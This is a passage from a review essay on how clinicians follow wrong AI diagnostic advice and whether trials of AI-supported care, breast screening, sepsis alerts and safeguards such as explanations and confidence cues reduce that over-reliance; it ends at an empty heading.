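How much of that gap is due to over-reliance depends on how much the comparison group gained from good advice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by only two points, which would suggest that missing good advice lowers scores only slightly. The physicians in Pakistan may have had more to gain, because they had trained with AI and received ready-made recommendations.

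The trial also can't show whether training helped, because every participant had received 20 hours of it. It shows only that the training didn't fully protect them against wrong advice.

### Whether the source of wrong advice matters

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnosis, have objected that the trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's wrong opinion may mislead a doctor in the same way. Both groups received their advice from GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether the same errors from another source would have done less harm.

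Other research makes the objection plausible. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* summarises an experiment in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones.

Researchers could test the objection by giving doctors the same wrong advice and varying only its stated source. One group would read that it came from a colleague, another from a textbook, and a third from AI. A fourth would receive no advice. Every group given advice would also need some cases where the advice was right, or the doctors might learn to reject all of it.

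In an invented example, doctors are right in 60% of cases without advice. With wrong advice, they are right in 48% of cases if it comes from a colleague, 46% if it comes from a textbook and 47% if it comes from an AI. The AI's wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 13 percentage points, but a colleague's lowers it by 12. If doctors with the AI's advice were right in only 40% of cases, the drop would be 20 points, and 8 of those would be specific to AI when compared with a colleague.

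Such an experiment would need about 1,560 answers per source to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy between two sources, when accuracy is around 50%. If each doctor judged six cases with wrong advice from one source, that would require at least 260 doctors per source. A small study that finds no difference therefore doesn't prove that the source is irrelevant.

Changing the label would also not test the effect of how the advice is written. A colleague might offer an opinion in one sentence, while a chatbot writes several confident paragraphs. Researchers could test this effect separately by presenting the same wrong diagnosis as a single line or as a polished argument.

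Nobody appears to have run the full experiment with text from a language model. The closest study is the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which wrong advice did similar harm whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. In the follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, but all the advice was correct. Neither experiment included a textbook as a source of advice.

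If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, doctors are no more likely to follow wrong advice from AI than from a person, and teaching them to question any suggestion might help as much as warning them about AI. Patients would still have reason to worry, because a popular language model can give the same wrong answer in thousands of hospitals and so mislead far more doctors than a mistaken colleague could.

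### Simulated consultations with a hidden comparison

A trial in Spain shows that simply counting how often clinicians follow advice can be misleading. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 family physicians and a simulated patient. An AI assistant analysed each conversation and suggested possible diagnoses. The physicians could see these suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the physicians could not see its suggestions.

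The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it. In 29 of those (57%), the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. The comparison group is needed to judge how much of this was over-reliance, because physicians might have made some of the same wrong diagnoses without seeing the suggestion.

But physicians also matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where they couldn't see it. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, leaving about 8 that the display might explain. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = 0.09). The trial is therefore compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it.

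Physicians and the assistant probably made the same mistakes partly because some symptoms point towards the wrong disease. The assistant also worked only from the conversation, which the physician's questions shaped. If a physician suspected the wrong disease and asked only about its symptoms, the assistant had mostly evidence for that disease. Some of the shared mistakes may therefore have come from the physician influencing the assistant.

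With the assistant, the adjusted share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included a correct one rose from 62% to 75%. Physicians' first diagnoses matched a right suggestion in 52% of consultations when they could see it and 39% when they couldn't. They also matched wrong suggestions more often when they could see them (21% versus 16%), but the increase was smaller.

The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter and fell by 8 in the easiest. But the researchers defined difficulty by how badly unassisted physicians had done in the same trial. This probably exaggerates the difference between hard and easy cases, because a case would count as hard if a few of those physicians had bad luck with it, and assisted physicians would then look better by comparison. One of the authors works for the company that makes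 the assistant.

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an earlier randomised study, also compared physicians who saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses with physicians who didn't. Those who saw the list gave significantly more diagnoses that matched it. Senior physicians and those who distrusted AI were more reluctant to accept its suggestions.

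### Distrust without rejection

Clinicians may accept wrong advice even when they trust it less. In the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 short cases with AI recommendations. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, but accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

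The participants accepted about 84% of the right recommendations and made the correct decision in 66% of all cases. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct in 48% of cases and rejecting every one in 52%, so they weren't accepting advice blindly. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

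The researchers didn't test whether the same person distrusted a recommendation and accepted it anyway, and the lower average rating for wrong advice doesn't prove that anyone did. If everyone had given 5 points to advice they accepted and 2.7 to advice they rejected, the wrong advice would still have averaged about 0.8 points lower, as it did in the study, because people rejected more of it.

Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, so they had plenty of evidence that it was unreliable. Only points in a game were at stake. Participants were asked to judge a recommendation, and no group diagnosed the cases without the AI, so the 50% doesn't measure how often the AI changed anyone's mind.

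Medical students also seem to have trouble telling whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 second-year students to rank the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and didn't change for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change.

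That result is less surprising than it may sound, since a student who changes a ranking because of the AI will naturally call it influential, and one who recognised the advice as harmful wouldn't have followed it. The weakest students improved the most, but some would probably have improved on a second attempt even without AI, and the study had no group that reconsidered the case without it.

### Older models and rarer mistakes

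All these experiments used models well behind the best available in late 2026, and some used errors that no model had made by itself.

| Experiment | Model | Source of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in Pakistan | GPT-4o | Errors that researchers planted |
| Simulated consultations | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | The assistant's own mistakes |
| Pilot study, mostly nurses | GPT-4 | Deliberately wrong alternatives |
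| Dermatology questions with citations | Llama-4 Scout | The model's own mistakes |
| Skin photographs | An image model, with explanations by GPT-4V | The image model's own mistakes |

Better models make fewer mistakes. The dermatology study also tested several models on questions from recent case reports, giving each the same search tool. Llama 4 got 38% of the questions wrong and GPT-5 got 20% wrong. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

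Fewer AI mistakes should mean fewer misled physicians, unless physicians also become much less careful. In the dermatology experiment, the physician was right and the AI wrong in 48 of 736 decisions, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48. If the AI made half as many mistakes, there might be 24 such decisions, and physicians would have to give up the right answer in about 70% of them, instead of 35%, to lose as many right answers.

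The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, though. Medical Economics describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on 302 of those cases. In cases this difficult, doctors rarely have a correct diagnosis that the AI could lead them to abandon, but they are also unlikely to notice when the AI is wrong.

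In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warning cues with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations in which researchers checked whether specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A computer program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is mildly reassuring, because wholesale copying would probably have made the two sets of notes easier to tell apart. But the analysis covered all consultations together, so it could easily have missed a few in which a doctor accepted a wrong assessment.

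## What happens to patients and to clinicians' skills in routine care

In the largest studies of AI in routine care, patients generally did as well with it as without it, and radiologists using it found more breast cancers. Most of these studies compare overall results and don't record when a clinician followed bad advice from the AI. Overall results don't reveal these mistakes if good advice prevents more mistakes than bad advice causes. There is less evidence on whether clinicians lose skill, and the result of the best-known study, of colonoscopy in Poland, has several possible explanations.

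### How much bad advice cancels out the good

The respiratory failure experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, provides figures for a rough calculation. Clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time unaided. They did 2.9 percentage points better with an ordinary AI model and 11.3 points worse with a systematically biased one. If a share *s* of cases carries the biased model's advice, accuracy changes by:

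(1 − *s*) × 2.9 − *s* × 11.3

Clinicians break even when *s* = 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%.

| Share of cases with the biased model's advice | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.9% |
| 10% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 73.1% |
| 30% | 71.6% |

A hospital could not safely treat the 20% as an acceptable error rate. The ordinary model also made mistakes, and the 2.9-point gain already includes their effect.

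The calculation assumes that every error does the same amount of harm. If each mistake the biased model caused did three times as much harm as each mistake the ordinary model prevented, the break-even share would be about 8%. The calculation also assumes that clinicians would respond to each kind of advice as they did in the experiment, however often they received it. In practice, they might become wary of a tool that was often wrong.

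The break-even share also depends heavily on the gain from good advice, which is small and therefore hard to measure precisely. If the true gain were 1.5 points, the break-even share would be about 12%. Clinicians who also saw an explanation of the ordinary model's predictions gained 4.4 points, which would raise the share to 28% if the loss from biased advice stayed the same.

Accuracy can also rise on average while falling for some patients. Suppose a model is biased only against a group that makes up 10% of patients. Average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, but accuracy for that group would fall by 11.3 points.

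### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is the strongest test so far of whether AI support leads radiologists to miss cancers. Researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to standard screening by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Lund University says the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

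With AI support, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do and found more cancers. They could still have relied too much on the software, finding many cancers that it marked but overlooking others that it didn't. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

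| | AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' preset criterion of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The result is compatible with an increase of up to 18%, so it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

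If radiologists had widely stopped looking at unmarked areas, interval cancers would probably have risen noticeably. Some radiologists may still have missed a cancer because the software didn't mark it. The trial can't identify those cases because it shows only the net effect of these misses and the cancers that AI helped to find.

Judging by the rates, screening with AI support found about 75 more cancers, but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of cancers, so the other 64 or so were probably cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, or that would never have caused symptoms. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.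 The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it is not yet clear how many women benefited.

### Breast screening in Germany

The German PRAIM study gives a closer view of how radiologists responded to individual alerts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI support and 201,079 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists without it. At least one author works for Vara, the company that makes the software.

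The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also provided a "safety net" for those it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read the mammogram without help, and an alert appeared only if they had judged it clear. They could then change their mind or reject the alert.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. These figures are adjusted (the raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0) because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for mammograms tagged as normal and switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this, giving most weight to mammograms that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without the AI software. The correction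 seems reasonable, but the result is less secure than one from a randomised trial.

The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejections were right. If one in 20 of the rejected alerts had pointed to a real cancer, radiologists would have dismissed about 58 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years.

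The "normal" tags could have caused the opposite problem. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with this tag, compared with 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group that the software had also classed as normal. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the tags may have led them to miss about 16 cancers.

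That estimate is very uncertain, because the numbers are small and radiologists' choice of program could have affected them. Even if it is right, the safety net found far more cancers than were missed because of the tags. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 would have gone undetected without the safety net, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

More than half of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

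### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has hosted the largest tests of a language model in real consultations. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but isn't a doctor. While the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult checks them with OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

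*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits from early 2025, when Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

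Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients' health. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

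The AI group and the comparison group drew their patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

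Reviewers again rated the notes of AI-assisted clinicians more highly, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. The better notes didn't clearly improve patients' health, perhaps partly because most patients in primary care recover anyway. The failure rate was 2%, which left little room for even a useful tool to reduce it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might do better.

AI feedback can also improve notes without improving care much. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, asked health workers at two Nigerian clinics to write a care plan for each patient and revise it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who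 had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The health workers accepted about a third of the model's suggestions. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's, so being free to reject advice did little to filter out unhelpful suggestions. But they had less training than doctors, and they knew their plans wouldn't affect the patient's treatment.

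### Harmful advice that reached the notes

Penda's clinics also provide a rare record of clinicians following harmful AI advice in real care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians clicked a button to use an earlier version of AI Consult. The physicians judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, most often because it recommended an inappropriate medicine.

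Clinicians appear to have followed the AI's harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67 visits, or 4.6% of the total. In 118 visits, the AI's advice reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes.

By this count the tool helped more often than it harmed, but the count does not reflect how serious each risk was. The reviewers also had no comparison group, so some of the 67 clinicians might have made the same decision without AI. Follow-up checks found no patients who had been harmed.

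In the later trial, clinicians erred much more often by not following good advice than by following bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

These totals set a minimum for under-reliance. Even if all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, 521 unjustified responses still involved advice that the clinician rejected at least in part. At most 82 of those could have concerned advice that the experts hadn't rated as safe, so clinicians wrongly rejected some or all of a mostly or definitely safe alert in at least 439 cases. Over-reliance on unsafe alerts can have occurred at most 42 times, because the experts rated only 42 alerts as unsafe to any degree.

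Clinicians may notice the mistakes that AI prevents more easily than the ones it causes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Kenyan clinician who said she would have sent a sick child home if AI Consult had not helped her spot the illness, which a specialist later confirmed. If the tool had instead wrongly reassured her, she would have sent the child home and might never have learned of the mistake.

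Only a few such mistakes come to light through legal claims. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

### Sepsis alerts and patients' outcomes

The evidence is more mixed for risk prediction than for breast screening. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's first sepsis model in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. But they tested how accurate its predictions were, not whether patients did better when staff received its alerts.

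Even a weak model can speed up treatment. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised test of Epic's model with about 600 emergency department patients in Cleveland. When doctors and pharmacists received its alerts, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without them. The alerts may have helped simply by prompting someone to look at the patient sooner.

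Results for TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, look much better than those for Epic's first model. In a 2022 study, Katharine Henry and colleagues found that TREWS identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In another 2022 study, Roy Adams and colleagues examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours.

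This doesn't prove that TREWS saved lives, because all the patients had the system and the researchers compared them by how quickly clinicians responded. Clinicians may respond faster on a quiet ward, where patients probably get better care anyway.

In a 2024 paper, Aaron Boussina and colleagues compared hospital deaths from sepsis before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced another AI system, COMPOSER. They estimate that it reduced these deaths by 1.9 percentage points. This comparison avoids the problem of clinicians choosing when to respond, but other improvements in care over the same period could explain some of the fall.

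The best randomised evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a system that didn't use AI. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced electronic alerts to 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alerts used a simple rule about breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. An AI system should therefore have to do better than a simple rule, not just better than no alert.

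Doctors may also mistake a sepsis score for independent evidence when it partly reflects their own suspicions. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on about 77,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Using predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. Using only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a common test when sepsis is suspected, it did so 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

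### Alert fatigue

Frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore a tool, a problem researchers call alert fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied reminders that 112 primary care clinicians received from their record system. They reported in 2017 that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit.

Most alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were false, so a nurse who dismissed one without looking would usually have been right. Each false alarm would have reinforced the habit, making the nurse more likely to dismiss a true one.

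A tool that detects fewer cases can help more patients if staff respond to its alerts more often. Suppose one tool flags 80 of every 100 patients with sepsis, but staff respond to half of its alerts. Another flags 60, and staff respond to 90% of its alerts. If staff respond to true and false alerts equally often, the first tool leads staff to help 40 patients with sepsis and the second leads them to help 54.

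Penda's staff encountered this problem when they tested AI Consult. At first, the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. The requests were reasonable, but officers couldn't meet them all without changing how they worked. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another before the officer had finished typing. Penda relaxed the threshold, fixed the repeated alerts and reserved interruptions for the most serious problems.

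Those changes alone weren't enough. In the first weeks, officers who could see the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as officers for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then coached staff and told them how often they left alerts unresolved and how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts, while it stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

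Ranking staff in this way could encourage over-reliance, because an officer can improve their score by following a wrong alert. The reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green signal. But they found no diagnostic error in the other 54% of red-alert visits, so some officers may have been right to leave the alert unresolved.

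### Colonoscopy without AI

Even if AI improves care while it is running, doctors who use it regularly might become worse at working without it. This loss of skill, or deskilling, would harm patients whenever the software was unavailable and make a doctor's independent check on the AI less useful.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the most direct evidence of deskilling, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used the software, so doctors couldn't choose it for particular patients. The researchers measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the change and the three months after it.

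| Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so adenomas were found in about 39 fewer patients than the earlier rate would predict. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall (P = 0.0089), which remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

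Doctors may have lost skill, but the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. Sánchez points out that the patients, the season or a longer-term trend could also have changed the detection rate. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so a heavier workload may have made doctors less thorough.

The detection rate with AI in Poland is another reason for caution. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before its introduction. Either something other than AI reduced detection in the later period, or the doctors had become less effective even with AI's help.

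If the whole fall was due to AI, a hospital could still improve detection overall by using AI often enough. With a gain of 9 points when AI is on and a loss of 6 when it is off, doctors would need to use AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies. With a gain of 14 points, they would need to use it in more than 30%. This calculation assumes that the gains from the trials would last, which the Polish results give some reason to doubt. It also treats all adenomas alike, although in the first trial AI mostly helped doctors find small ones.

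Doctors might also have changed their habits without losing any ability. A doctor used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less actively when no box can appear. If so, a reminder might restore detection quickly, whereas lost skill would require practice to rebuild. Three months of data can't show which of these happened or whether the effect lasts.

Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other direct evidence on doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, though the search was not exhaustive. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before they used AI. Doctors who train with it from the start may never fully develop the skill, and a study of experienced doctors can't show whether that happens.

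### Learning from the tool

AI can also teach clinicians to avoid mistakes. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see its alerts, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, but the tool itself did the scoring, so officers may partly have learned to write notes that scored well. They also had the tool throughout, so the result doesn't show how well they would have worked if Penda had switched it off.

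## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance

Researchers have tested several ways to stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice, but none is clearly reliable yet. Warning signals and well-timed reminders raised doctors' scores in small trials. Explanations helped in some experiments but not others. Asking clinicians to record their own view first made less difference than one might expect. Nearly all of these tests used written cases or past scans.

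### What counts as success

A good safeguard leads clinicians to reject more of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice. *From model failure to system harm* argues that the aim is well-calibrated reliance, not simply more or less of it.

A measure that makes clinicians distrust all AI advice can look successful in a study where most of the advice is wrong. Suppose clinicians follow 90% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice on yes-or-no cases. A blanket warning that AI makes mistakes lowers both figures by 20 points. A selective warning, which appears mainly when the advice is wrong, lowers only the second. The table shows how many of 100 cases the clinicians would get right.

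| Share of advice that is wrong | No warning | Blanket warning | Selective warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62 | 70 | 76 |
| 50% | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 10% | 86 | 70 | 88 |

The blanket warning raises accuracy by 8 points when 70% of the advice is wrong, but lowers it by 16 points when 10% is wrong, an error rate closer to that of a good tool in a clinic. Researchers can tell the two kinds of warning apart only if they report results for right and wrong advice separately, but several trials of safeguards give only an overall score.

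### Explanations

Explanations of the AI's advice hardly helped clinicians in Jabbour's respiratory failure experiment, though in principle they let a clinician check the AI's reasons against the patient and notice when the reasons don't fit. With the biased model, image-based explanations raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%, AuntMinnieEurope reports, a difference that chance could explain.

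Explanations have also added little to the overall benefit of AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but this further gain was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists gained significantly from explanations, but only by 2.8 points over AI without them.

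Written explanations seem riskier for patients than for doctors. In skin-image experiments by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), members of the public lost the most accuracy when a wrong prediction came with a written explanation. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves didn't match. A lay person could see the mismatch without knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

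The primary care physicians in the same research did best with the prediction alone, though this may have been chance. But their confidence matched their accuracy better when they had written explanations. That could help in practice, since a doctor who knows when they are unsure can ask a colleague.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists did better with explanations, but apparently not because they caught more mistakes. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI scans. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

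| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed it when diagnosis and explanation were right | Radiologists followed it when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 90% | 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% | 30% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 88% | 80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation, but followed wrong advice about as often. Part of their advantage probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason in steps made its diagnoses more accurate. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but disappeared when they compared only cases in which GPT-4's answers were equally good in every format.

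When GPT-4's advice was wrong, doctors did worst if it came as a list of five diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. But GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in only seven cases, and these may have been hard cases that radiologists would also have got wrong without AI.

Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, produced the most encouraging result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in Milan, where six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with its suggested ratings, and finally with heat maps as well. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the suggestion before making their own reading, they followed 65 of 180 wrong ratings (36%) without heat maps and 32 (18%) with them. They still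 seemed to use good advice, as their accuracy on mammograms with unaltered ratings was 90.1% with AI and heat maps, compared with 86.2% unaided.

The heat maps may not explain all of the improvement. They were always shown in the last round, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time, although at least a month passed between rounds. The researchers also altered the ratings after the AI had produced them. If they left the heat maps unchanged, a map might not have matched the false rating, which would have given the radiologists a clue that the rating was wrong. When an AI system makes its own mistake, the heat map may match it. In another study, reported by Euronews (2024), radiologists and other physicians quickly trusted "local" explanations, which point to features of the particular image, even when the AI was wrong.

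### Confidence cues and withheld predictions

A confidence cue shows clinicians how likely advice is to be right, so they know when to check it more carefully. In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a combination of two such cues on 72 physicians, who each judged six written cases and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light confidence rating for each recommendation.

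Three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the colour. According to Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green meant 100%, and orange meant anything in between.

Physicians who saw the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But half of the recommendations contained planted errors, far more than a good tool would make. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. The average gain would then be about 1.5 points in a clinic where 10% of the advice was wrong. The 7.6-point average is also consistent with cues that raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by about 5 when it was right. In that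 case, the clinic's average score would fall by about 2 points.

The traffic light also works only if the three models detect bad advice. They may detect errors that a researcher inserted more easily than errors that a language model made, especially as one of the three, GPT-5.1, also generated the recommendations. If all three miss the same error, the doctor could see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

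Some designers go further and hide doubtful predictions, a method called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians read real patients' records and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes of respiratory failure. Some saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw a message that "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm. The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or the system would have withheld it.

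| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction.

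This was close to a best case for the method. The researchers already knew each patient's diagnosis, so they could hide every wrong prediction and very few right ones. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. On the other hand, clinicians always assessed the cases without AI first, so tiredness might explain some of the later mistakes.

### Recording a view before seeing the advice

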